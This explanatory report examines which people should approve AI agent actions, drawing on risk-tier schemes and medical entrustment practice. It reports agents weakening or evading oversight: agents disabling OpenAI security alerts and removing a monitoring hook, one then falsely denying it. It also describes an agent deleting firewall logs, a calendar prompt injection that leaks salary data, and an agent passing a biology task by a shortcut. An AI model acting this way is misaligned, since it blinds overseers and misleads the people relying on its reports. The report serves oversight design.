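# Deciding which people may approve which AI agent actions

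## Why it matters who approves an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. When a customer complains about a late parcel, for example, an agent can look up the order, issue a refund and email the customer, whereas a chatbot only writes a reply. Companies use agents to write and run code, deal with customers and buy supplies, and many require a person to approve the riskier actions first. An overseer is anyone whose job is to supervise an agent, and an approver is an overseer who decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. Organisations have thought a good deal about when an approver must step in, but much less about who the approver should be.

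Definitions of an agent vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, gives a workable list of parts. A language model does the planning. Written instructions set the agent's role and limits, and a memory may hold information from earlier work. Tools connect the model to other systems, and they largely determine how much damage a mistake can do. An agent whose tools only read a database can leak its contents. If the agent also has a tool that writes to the database, it can alter or delete the records too.

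### How an agent proposes an action

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh describe how an agent turns a goal into actions. The user states the goal in plain language, and the model interprets it and breaks it into steps. When a step involves the outside world, the model writes a short request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the number of an order to cancel. Other software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model may then revise its plan. Passi and Singh stress that the user hands over the choice of how to reach the goal as well as the work. A misreading at any stage carries forward into the next one.

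The model only writes a request for an action, so the software around it can hold the request back. An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until an approver decides. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, describes a typical procedure. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it, and sends the pending request and a saved copy of the agent's state to the company's own application. The application returns an approval or a rejection, and the same run resumes. Because the company can store the saved state, the decision can come much later. The approver also doesn't have to be the person using the agent.

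OpenAI's guide doesn't identify a better person, either. It describes the decision as one for "a person or policy". The guide's sample program, which cancels a customer's order, prints a notice that approval is required and then approves the request itself. Developers are meant to replace this placeholder, but it shows that the software for an approval step can be complete before anyone has thought about who will give the approval.

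### Rules that fix when a person decides

Most written guidance on agents is also about when to ask for approval. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make human oversight one of ten principles for managing agents. They want people to decide at defined points, which organisations should choose according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. They cite four triggers from Singapore's framework: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. They also describe what an approver can do with a request. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets the approver accept, edit or reject it. An organisation could follow all of this guidance and still send every request to the wrong person.

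Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to the technology news site TechInformed, the agencies want human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. IMDA gives similar examples of steps that might need approval, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

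Guidance understandably focuses more on which actions are dangerous than on who should approve them, because an authority can write one list of dangerous actions for thousands of organisations, whereas the right approver depends on who works at each one. European law, however, will require organisations to assign oversight of high-risk AI systems to competent people. Passi and Singh also ask organisations to specify who can halt an agent or revoke its access and, in high-stakes settings, to identify what expertise a person needs to judge its work. They leave each organisation to find out whether a given employee has that expertise.

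The figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that it matters who reviews an agent's action, not only that somebody does. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

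Anthropic published these numbers to support its decision to replace most such requests with an automated check, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose. People may well be more careful at work. Some testers presumably approved the command without reading it, while others may have read it without recognising the danger, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The fall over a long session suggests flagging attention, which changing the approver would not fix by itself. Matching people to actions better helps when the approver reads the command but doesn't recognise the danger.

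A careful reader can miss an agent's error if they lack the right knowledge. Passi and Singh watched researchers in a computational biology laboratory test agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the error only when it reviewed the agent's procedure. A diligent reviewer from outside the field, given a tidy output file and plausible figures, would have had little reason to object.

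### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI updated a public report on two recent incidents in which agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. ABC News gave the details a day later in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

In the first incident, which OpenAI dates to 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat service, and it treated that instruction as a reason to switch off the alerts. In the second incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent migrating a program removed the program's connection to the monitoring system so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. ABC News reported that both agents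 had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and that both read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said that the behaviour could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

Whoever wrote the instruction about Slack was presumably entitled to give it, because it concerned messages sent during a search. But in most organisations security alerts belong to the security team, and an engineer who wants a repair finished has no power to waive them. Suppose a gate had stopped the agent and referred the decision to the person running the session, as coding tools commonly do. That person could have said whether the repair worked, but would not necessarily have known who relied on the alerts or what would be missed without them.

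The migration would have required more skill from an approver. The agent's later statement about the monitor was false, so an approver who relied on its account of the change could have approved it without noticing the removal. To catch the removal, the approver would have had to compare the old program with the new one and recognise what the missing part did. The person most likely to have both the authority and the skill is an engineer responsible for the monitoring system, who may have had no connection with either task.

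The cyber agencies had described a similar case in May. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a company has an agent install software updates and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch to every machine and clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. According to TechInformed, the agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a human reviewer approves it. This works only if the reviewer is not the insider and knows why the logs matter.

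### One company and four possible approvers

Suppose a medium-sized company runs an agent that can search customer records, email a customer, pay a supplier, and change access permissions on the live database the business depends on. Four employees could approve its actions: a support clerk, an accounts clerk, a senior engineer and the finance director. The company could work out which actions need approval by sorting them by the harm they could do, but that wouldn't settle which of the four should approve each one. To decide that, it helps to consider a bad request that looks ordinary.

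| Proposed action | A bad version that looks ordinary | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Search customer records | The agent opens every customer's file to answer one complaint | Support clerk |
| Email a customer | The message promises a refund that company policy does not allow | Support clerk |
| Pay a supplier | The invoice is correct except for the bank account number | Accounts clerk |
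| Change database permissions | One analyst needs to read a table, and the change lets a whole department alter it | Senior engineer |

The finance director outranks the other three but does not appear in the last column. If asked to approve the permission change, the director would see a line of technical text and the agent's explanation of it, but could not check whether the explanation matched the text. Refusing every such request would be safe but would stop the engineers from working. Approving them would add a senior name to the record without adding a real check. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

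Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked its agent, Claude, to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and an automated check caught the mismatch. A company that routed requests by topic might well have sent this one to its finance director because it concerned billing, but spotting the fault required knowing what the role permits.

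Rank still matters for some approvals. A company may sensibly reserve large payments for the director, who answers for the budget and can say whether the company should spend the money at all. But the accounts clerk is more likely to notice that the supplier's bank details changed last week. The person with authority to commit the company and the person able to see what is wrong with a request can be different people, and a payment may need both. A senior engineer isn't the right approver for every action either, since reading database permissions doesn't prepare someone to judge an invoice or a letter to an angry customer.

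### Why medicine is the comparison

Doctors have long had to decide who may do risky work, and they give such work to partly trained colleagues every day. A resident is a qualified doctor in specialist training who treats patients under supervision. The attending (in Britain, the consultant) is the fully trained doctor who supervises residents and is responsible for the patient. At night, a resident may put a drainage tube into a patient's chest while the attending is at home, available by phone. Someone has to judge beforehand that this resident can do this procedure with that much help. Years of service are not enough to judge by, because a resident can have done one procedure fifty times and another never.

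Medical supervision is also well documented. Training bodies publish rules on how closely an attending must supervise, along with scales for deciding when a resident is ready for more independence. Hospitals record deaths and complications, so researchers can study whether patients fared worse when residents had more freedom. In this comparison, the approver is like the resident, who has to earn permission for each kind of work. The comparison is imperfect because an attending can watch a resident perform a procedure, whereas an approver produces only a yes or a no. If someone correctly approves a hundred harmless requests, there is no way to tell from those approvals whether they studied the requests.

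## Sorting agent actions into risk classes

A company has to group agent actions by risk before it can decide who may approve them. A risk class is a group of actions that the company treats alike because the harm they could do is similar in size, spread and reversibility. Most published schemes call these classes tiers. The company sets the rules for each class once, and software places every new request in a class before the action runs.

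### Reading the request

Suppose the example company's agent asks to pay a supplier £2,300 against an invoice. Software can read the operation (a payment), the target (a particular bank account), the amount, and the data involved (the invoice and the supplier's details).

Some schemes classify an action only by the tool it uses. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives every tool a fixed risk level, which is low if the tool only reads and medium or high if it sends, deletes, shares, pays or updates. Such a list is easy to maintain, but one tool can do very different amounts of damage. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore rates the whole request, on a scale from R0 for read-only requests to R3. Renaming a file in the user's own workspace is R1, and emailing an outsider is R2. A narrow search may be R0, but a request to the same tool can be R2 or R3 if its details broaden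 its scope.

Where an action takes effect can matter as much as what it does. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, an agent may change files inside the user's project but must ask before changing anything elsewhere. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

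The request alone may not contain enough information to judge an action's risk. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that also reads the user's task and the agent's earlier steps. It lets a request run if those sources supply details such as the recipient and the amount. It asks a person if a safety-critical detail is missing, if the authority for the action is hearsay, or if several objects fit the description. For example, a company with two suppliers called Harris would want the reviewer to ask which one "pay Harris" refers to, even if the bill is small.

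### Scoring the possible harm

Nearly every scheme sorts actions by severity and reversibility. Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, defines the "stakes" of an action as how much harm it could cause if the agent takes it in error. Drafting an internal note has low stakes, scheduling an appointment has medium stakes, and moving money has high stakes. Reversibility is how easy it is to undo the consequences. An action's severity doesn't determine its reversibility, since a large order may be easy to cancel, while a trivial public post under someone's name may be permanent.

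Neither stakes nor reversibility has a natural unit, so Bahidika suggests stand-ins. For stakes, an organisation can use the money at risk, the number of third parties affected and its exposure to regulators. For reversibility, it can ask whether the action can be undone automatically, how long that remains possible and whether outsiders can see the action. Each organisation has to choose its own measures, but Bahidika says it should document them so that an auditor can check them.

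The number of people affected should probably have its own score. An email with a wrong price does little damage if it goes to one customer but a lot if it goes to the whole mailing list, even though the operation and the text are identical. The time before the harm shows also matters, because a company can reverse a mistake only if somebody notices it in time. For example, a one-day window for recalling a bank payment is little help if the company learns of the error three weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

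It is easy to score how reversible an action is and overlook whether its effects can be undone. For example, an engineer can reset a database permission in seconds, but that doesn't repair any records the wrong department altered while it had access.

### Turning scores into a class

The simplest rule classifies an action by its worst factor. In Bahidika's scheme, an action needs approval if it has high stakes or is hard to reverse, and falls into the strictest tier if it is catastrophic or irreversible. Read literally, this rule would put every email in the strictest tier, because Bahidika describes sending an email as intrinsically irreversible. Yet the scheme puts non-critical emails in a tier where the agent may proceed and tell the user. A company has to weigh stakes and reversibility together, or it will forbid its agent to answer customers by email.

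Averaging risk scores can hide a high score among several low ones. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates whole AI systems, gave a hypothetical tool-using agent an average score of 2.08. It still placed the agent in its high-risk tier because the agent scored 3 on two dimensions: how far it reaches and how many ways data can leave it.

*CASEL* (2026) multiplies instead. Its formula for the expected loss from one action is

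r = p × c

where p is the probability that the action is wrong and c is the consequence if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A payment with a 1% chance of error and a consequence of 0.9 scores 0.009. A file edit with a 30% chance of error and a consequence of 0.03 also scores 0.009. Most companies would still want to treat them differently, because they can absorb many bad edits but perhaps not one bad payment. CASEL records a separate reversibility class as well, and its controller can choose among six responses, which include testing the action in isolation and asking the user to clarify.

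Risk depends on how likely an agent is to make a mistake and how serious the consequences would be. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but a payment to the wrong account costs the same whichever model made it. If a company wants its risk classes to still apply after the model is updated, it should base them mainly on consequences and use the agent's error rate to help decide how often a person checks its actions.

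However it scores risk, the software also needs an order for applying its decisions. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) apply prohibitions first, then automatic permissions, and send the rest to a person. They warn that coarse classes block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

### How the published schemes compare

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sets out three tiers, while Bahidika has four. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends matching the strength of the permission check to the risk.

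| Scheme | Runs without asking | Middle tier | Waits for a person | Strictest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Low-risk, reversible actions | Medium-risk actions go ahead and the operator is aware of them | High-risk or irreversible actions | None |
| Bahidika | Low-stakes, reversible actions (Auto) | Medium-stakes actions go ahead and the user can revoke them (Notify) | High-stakes or hard-to-reverse actions (Approve) | Catastrophic or irreversible actions, which the agent may not take or which need several people's authorisation (Forbid) |
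| Surapani and colleagues | Low-risk reads, with logging | The server checks medium-risk actions | External messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments | None |

The schemes agree on the extremes, requiring approval for a large payment but not for reading a document. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* reports that the six cyber agencies' guidance also calls for explicit "do-not-do" rules, which create something like a forbidden tier.

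The sources differ over ordinary work in the middle tier. Surapani and colleagues would have a person approve an email to a customer because it is an external message, whereas Bahidika would let the agent send a templated reply and notify someone. For the middle tier's checks, Surapani and colleagues rely on a server, while AWS and Bahidika rely on a person to see a notice and understand it, perhaps quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving the user about 30 seconds to cancel. Someone who couldn't have judged the action at an approval gate is unlikely to judge it any better in that time.

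The human oversight principle that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus provides general criteria for choosing when a person decides, rather than fixed tiers. It also lets organisations relax their approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. A company has more freedom than it would with a table of tiers, but it has to sort agent actions itself.

### A pilot on 177 incidents

Bahidika applied the four tiers to incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, which held 1,449 incidents in April 2026. Annotators had already classified 214 of them under a scheme covering how autonomously the system acted and how much harm followed. Bahidika took the 177 with usable entries for both and used a grid to convert each pair of entries into a tier. This put 121 incidents (68%) in Auto, 9 (5%) in Notify, 6 (3%) in Approve and 41 (23%) in Forbid.

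Three annotators had coded some of the incidents separately, so Bahidika could check whether their entries led to the same tier. Pairs of annotators had Cohen's kappa scores between 0.58 and 0.77, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This level of agreement is respectable, although one of the three pairs had only eight incidents in common.

The tier figures are much less informative than they look. Bahidika's framework sorts actions by stakes and reversibility, but the pilot used autonomy and the harm that had already happened. Its grid sends every incident with actual tangible harm to Forbid, so the 23% is the share of incidents that ended in such harm. An approval gate has to classify an action before anyone knows the outcome. The grid also puts near misses in a lower tier than accidents, so the same reckless action could land in Approve or Forbid depending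 on whether luck prevented the damage.

Bahidika argues that the framework would most plausibly have prevented or softened the 26 of 41 harmful events that involved medium or high autonomy. The article treats the other 15 as Notify cases, although its own grid puts them in Forbid. Bahidika calls the pilot exploratory and acknowledges that the estimate assumes perfect enforcement. The pilot suggests that people can describe finished incidents fairly consistently, but it did not test whether they can sort proposed actions correctly.

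### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, although they can look like risk classes.

- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
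- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants a sign-off on a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

These roles classify a working relationship. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five with the same agent, tools and request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent searches for literature at every level, and the search is equally harmless each time, even though the user's involvement changes. A single relationship can also cover actions of very different risk, as when an accounts clerk works with an agent that both looks up invoices and pays them.

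The word "approver" can be confusing here because tiering schemes reserve approval for dangerous actions, whereas Feng and colleagues recommend their approver level for work with many lower-stakes decisions and their operator level for high-stakes work that demands expertise. They also leave open how an agent that is supposed to seek approval for consequential actions can reliably identify them. A company therefore needs risk classes even after it has chosen the user's role. In *PegasusAI Studio*, which has both, the user chooses among assist, approve and autopilot settings, and the approve setting distinguishes routine changes from risky ones.

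### Where the sorting breaks down

#### Small actions that add up

A series of harmless steps can produce a harmful result. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords once and then makes 25 small uploads. No single step triggers a gate, but together they leak the passwords. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this problem a "cumulative authorization failure" and points out that the final action shows no sign of it. Even an expert approver who sees only that action lacks the evidence to refuse it.

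Bahidika proposes that software count recent changes, outside contacts and sensitive reads, compare the sequence of actions with known patterns, and apply the highest tier that any of these checks produces. Nobody has yet evaluated that design. CASEL keeps a running total of expected losses, which remains valid when errors are related because expected values can be added either way. But many near-zero losses can still add up to very little, so the total reveals a gradual data leak only if the expected loss for each upload reflects what the agent read earlier.

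There is no established way to limit what an agent may accumulate over a whole task. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements, and this limit was the only requirement that no family covered more than partially.

In the example company, an agent might look up customers one at a time until it had copied the entire list. Each search would run without approval, so none of the four employees would see it. If a search counter stopped the agent, the support clerk might not be the right person to ask for approval. The clerk can tell whether one search fits one complaint, but may never have dealt with the data protection questions raised by copying the whole list.

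#### Context that changes the class

Bahidika notes that sending an email might belong in Auto inside a test environment and in Approve when it comes from an executive's account. The company can distinguish these cases by checking the sender and the environment. Other cases depend on how the request arose. In an example from *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), one agent reads a phone number from a contacts list and another writes it into calendar notes. Whether that is acceptable depends on who can see the calendar and why the agent needed the number.

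Surapani and colleagues describe a more deliberate case. A user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The agent then tries to look up the salary and send the email. A check at the email service would find valid credentials and an external recipient, much as it would for a message the user wanted. A check that follows the whole task would show that the request came from the invitation, but it is easier to bypass, so Surapani and colleagues recommend using several layers of checks.

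#### An agent that describes its own action

Software that sorts actions into risk classes may need to know an action's purpose or how sensitive the data is. Surapani and colleagues warn that if no trusted system supplies those facts, the decision may rest on information from the model the software is supposed to control. An agent could then lower the risk class of its own request by calling it routine maintenance. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a model that has misunderstood the task may describe its action wrongly.

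A company should be careful with an agent's account of its own actions. OpenAI's migration agent, for example, falsely denied removing a monitoring connection. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning along with an impact assessment and the history of the run. The reasoning may help a reviewer understand the request, but it is poor evidence for choosing the risk class. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes recording tool use and the source of each file's contents without relying on the agent's account. The automated reviewer in *SAFETY SENTRY* treats claims of prior approval as hostile if they would excuse acts such as stealing passwords or tampering with audit records.

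Even when an agent reports its actions truthfully, the software can misclassify them if the agent's tools are mislabelled. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool's published description may no longer match what its code does. A company that sorts requests by their contents therefore also has to check that a tool labelled "read" only reads data.

### Classifying the company's four actions

The table uses Bahidika's tier names to classify the example company's agent actions. The classes are a reasonable starting point and would change with the company's size and business.

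| Action | Severity and people affected | Can the company undo it? | When harm shows | Usual class | A detail that raises the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search one customer's record | Low, one customer | It cannot take back a disclosure | Perhaps never | Auto | The search returns every customer |
| Email a customer | Medium, one customer | It can only send a correction | Hours or days | Notify | The message promises money |
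| Pay a supplier | High, the company and the supplier | Only if the bank recovers the money | Days or weeks | Approve | The bank account is new |
| Change database permissions | High, possibly every customer | It can reset the permission but not retrieve copied data | Perhaps months | Approve | The change widens the agent's own access |

Software can apply much of this table on its own. It can count the records in a search and flag a new bank account by comparing the invoice with the last one. It cannot easily verify that the supplier changed banks. An accounts clerk might know, or would at least know to call the supplier on a number from an earlier invoice.

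The published schemes give little help in finding that clerk. AWS wants a log of each reviewer's identity, reasons and decision time, and a secondary reviewer if the primary one doesn't respond, but it sets no test of competence for either. Bahidika's strictest tier may require several people to authorise an action, but two finance directors could meet that requirement for a database change that neither understands. IMDA asks organisations to audit human oversight regularly, which could expose a poor approver after the fact. Feng and colleagues come closest. In their account of the consultant role, they say that an agent should know what expertise its user can offer, but they don't explain how anyone would establish that expertise.

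A company can't match approvers to actions by clearing people for a whole risk class. Paying a supplier and changing database permissions both belong in the Approve class because a mistake in either could do serious harm. The accounts clerk can judge the payment and the senior engineer can judge the permission change, but clearing them for everything in Approve would let each of them decide both.

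## How medicine decides what a trainee may do unsupervised

A medical licence covers too much work for a supervisor to judge a trainee's readiness for all of it at once, so many training programmes clear trainees for one entrustable professional activity (EPA) at a time. An EPA is a unit of professional work, such as performing appendectomies, that a programme can hand to a trainee once they have shown they can do it unsupervised. Olle ten Cate, who researches medical education at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, proposed the idea in 2005. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) reports that more than 450 journal articles had the word "entrustable" in their title or abstract by May 2020.

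Programmes had previously tried to assess trainees against long lists of personal competencies, such as communication and professionalism, which can seem remote from daily work on a ward. An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is an item in a job description, such as removing gallbladders. A surgeon who does this needs steady hands, sound judgement and the ability to discuss with a patient whether the operation is necessary. With an EPA, assessors consider these abilities together when they decide whether a trainee can now remove gallbladders without help.

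An activity is an EPA only if other people can rely on the result without checking it. If a medical student ranks the possible causes of a patient's symptoms but a supervisor always reviews the list before anyone acts on it, ten Cate and Taylor regard the task as an exercise. A student nurse who takes a temperature and records it without a second check has made a small but real contribution to care. By this test, approving an agent's action is an EPA if the action runs as soon as the approver agrees.

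Programmes also have to decide how finely to divide the work. In *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)*, Ten Cate, Chen and colleagues (2015) recommend not much more than ten formal decisions per trainee per year, because hundreds of tiny permissions would lose their significance. They consider "care for acute or new patients" too broad for a focused decision. The published lists they collected range from 4 EPAs for the first year of psychiatry to 76 for three years of family medicine, so there is no standard size. A company that wrote an EPA for every tool its agent can use would probably have too many.

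### Five levels of supervision

Entrustment is a decision to let a person do a defined task under a stated amount of supervision. The usual scale has five levels. Ten Cate and colleagues match the middle three to the categories of the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits residency programmes in the United States. The definitions in the last column come from the version of ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) in force since July.

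| Level | What the trainee may do | ACGME category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | None |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Direct supervision: the supervising doctor is present for the key parts, or monitors remotely as they happen |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor outside the room but quickly available | Indirect supervision: the supervising doctor is not watching but is immediately available to guide the resident or to supervise directly |
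| 4 | Act unsupervised, with at most distant oversight | Oversight: the supervising doctor is available to review the work and give feedback afterwards |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | None, although a separate rule says that senior residents should supervise junior ones |

ACGME's direct supervision doesn't exactly match level 2, which requires a supervisor in the room, because ACGME also accepts remote monitoring unless the specialty's committee rules it out. ACGME also requires programmes to consider the patient's condition as well as the resident's ability. A resident who normally puts in chest drains with the attending elsewhere in the hospital may need the attending at the bedside if the patient is unusually frail. Residents must know the limits of their own authority, and programmes must tell them when to contact a supervisor.

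In September 2026, ACGME published a proposed revision of these requirements that would take effect in July 2028. It keeps the three categories, but each programme would need a written policy covering all patient care. The policy would have to explain how the programme assesses whether a resident is ready to act with some independence and to supervise junior residents. A programme could then hardly assume that seniority alone makes a resident able to supervise.

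### How Veterans Affairs codes an operation

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, has a more detailed scheme for the operating room. Its 2012 *Resident Supervision PocketCard* lists six codes.

- A: the attending performs the operation, and a resident may assist.
- B: the attending scrubs in and takes part, but the resident performs major portions.
- C: the attending watches and gives direction in the operating room without scrubbing in.
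- D: the attending is in the operating suite and immediately available.
- E: the patient needs immediate care to save their life or prevent serious impairment, and someone has contacted the attending.
- F: a routine bedside or clinic procedure takes place in the operating room, and the record identifies an attending.

The attending's involvement decreases from code A to code D. Code E is outside that sequence because it reflects the patient's emergency, not the resident's skill. According to the card, staff should use A to D instead if an attending is present at an emergency operation. Under the description of code E in the department's surgery software, which WorldVistA publishes, any resident may provide emergency care but must contact the supervising practitioner as soon as possible and record what they discussed. An organisation that requires approval for an agent's actions may want a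 similar exception for emergencies, with a distinct code so that nobody later mistakes an emergency approval for evidence of competence.

The codes may have changed since 2012, because VHA, the department's health service, lists a newer supervision handbook from November 2019. Good codes also don't guarantee good supervision. GAO's *VA Health Care* (2003), a report by US congressional auditors, found that the department could not assure adequate supervision of its residents. The department did not know whether its medical centres had adopted the national requirements for supervising diagnosis, treatment and discharge. Officials required a review of only one specific rule, on the availability of a supervisor who did not need to be in the operating or procedural room.

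### From a morning's observation to a formal decision

The routine check-up of a stable adult is one of the first EPAs a medical student might earn. In the version ten Cate and colleagues describe, the student measures heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, explains each step to the patient, and reports the results to the team. The EPA covers only patients aged 18 or over whose circulation is stable. The student must have taken each measurement at least five times before anyone considers entrusting them with the EPA.

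To gather evidence, a nurse, doctor or other experienced professional watches the student do ordinary work for perhaps 5 to 15 minutes, gives feedback and records a judgement. For this EPA, the student needs at least two satisfactory observations of every measurement. A qualified professional also discusses a case with the student, asking why they acted as they did and what they would have done if the patient had shown different signs. The second question lets the supervisor explore situations that may not occur during an observation. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking more bluntly, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?"

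Supervisors also make on-the-spot decisions, which the literature calls ad hoc entrustment. For example, a supervisor might let a student check a patient alone one afternoon because a colleague who knows the patient is nearby. The permission covers only that patient on that afternoon. It depends on the student, the staffing and the supervisor's attitude to risk. Ten Cate and colleagues accept that such decisions often rest on gut feeling and limited information, and they see little use in trying to make them consistent. A supervisor can note in the student's portfolio whether the decision proved justified, as evidence for later.

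A formal decision, or summative entrustment, gives the student lasting permission. Ten Cate and colleagues compare it to a driving licence. It needs a written record that other people can recognise, and Ten Cate and colleagues strongly recommend that several staff members sign it. For the routine check-up, the student gains permission to work at level 3, with a supervisor available but outside the room, before starting a second full-time clinical placement. The permission lapses after a year without practice. Ten Cate (2016), in *Entrustment as Assessment*, stresses that the decision combines a judgement of ability with a right to act, so a skilled student who has not received that right still has to wait for a supervisor.

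For residents in the United States, the formal stage involves a Clinical Competency Committee. ACGME requires the committee to have at least three members of the programme's teaching staff and to review every resident's evaluations at least twice a year. The committee advises the programme director, who makes the final decision on promotion. Residents still in training cannot sit on it, because ACGME does not want them deciding on their peers' promotion. ACGME has these committees assess progress against "milestones", which describe how a resident's abilities develop, but ten Cate proposes that they also consider entrustment.

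No general rule sets how much evidence is enough. For most small activities within a larger EPA, the medical school in Utrecht asks for two recent satisfactory observations and two satisfactory discussions. Riskier skills can take far longer. Ten Cate and Taylor cite research on colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which the usual threshold for independence was 140 supervised procedures, but it took 500 before every trainee in the study reached a 90% success rate. A committee that relied only on the 140-procedure threshold would have cleared some trainees too early. Ten Cate and Taylor want committees to use the numbers as guidelines and warn against a "calculation of competence".

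### Recording past help and setting future supervision

A Veterans Affairs code records how closely an attending supervised an operation, which can differ from how much supervision the resident needed. Suppose an attending scrubs in and assists because the patient has a weak heart, and the resident performs the main parts correctly without prompting. The operation is coded B. On a scale of how much help the resident needed, the rating would be very little help. On a scale of how much supervision the resident should get next, the rating might be indirect supervision for healthy patients and direct supervision for anyone with heart disease.

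Entrustment decisions use the last kind of scale. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest that assessors state, from what they observed, which level of supervision the trainee is ready for. This is a prediction about patients the trainee has not yet met. The form cannot show whether the prediction is right, but it makes assessors think about what will happen when nobody is watching. Ten Cate and Taylor point out that assessors often consider only what a decision means for the trainee, and that programmes tend to promote struggling trainees by default when there is too little evidence to hold them back. To bring patients into the decision, Ten Cate and Taylor added a section on what could go wrong to the written description of an EPA.

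Most records of agent approvals, such as the log AWS recommends, only describe the past. An accounts clerk's log might contain 400 approved payments, but somebody would still have to judge whether the clerk should handle payments to new bank accounts alone next month.

### Qualities besides skill

Supervisors consider more than technical ability before they let a trainee work unsupervised. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (Ten Cate and Chen, 2020) sorts the qualities found in earlier studies into five categories, whose initials spell "A RICH".

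- Agency is a readiness to act when something needs doing, even if it falls outside one's strict duties.
- Reliability means behaving conscientiously and predictably.
- Integrity means telling the truth and making decisions in the patient's interest.
- Capability is the ability to do the task in varied circumstances and in reasonable time, and to work well with others.
- Humility means knowing one's limits, asking for help and learning from mistakes.

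An earlier list by ten Cate and colleagues had ten qualities and described some of them more specifically. Honesty included admitting what one should have done but did not. Knowing one's limits was listed separately from being willing to ask for help, because a trainee may recognise that a task is beyond them and still not call anyone. The list also included self-confidence, with a warning that too much is dangerous.

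Humility matters particularly in medical training because the supervisor can step in. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* that this makes the trainee partly responsible for seeking help. An attending at home can rescue a patient only if the resident phones. A moderately skilled resident who phones early may therefore be safer than a more skilled one who hides their doubts.

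The same qualities seem relevant to approvers. An approver shows humility by passing a request they don't understand to someone else, and honesty by admitting that they approved something without reading it. A company that judged its approvers on speed would discourage both.

### Entrusting the agent or the approver

An approval gate involves an agent and a person, and an organisation can apply entrustment to either.

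Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, treat the AI system as the trainee. They discuss AI in medical education, where software may screen applications to medical school or assess the quality of teachers' feedback. They propose judging whether to trust a tool with such a task by its ability (doing the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (which they interpret as alignment with ethical principles). They also propose an entrustment scale for AI.

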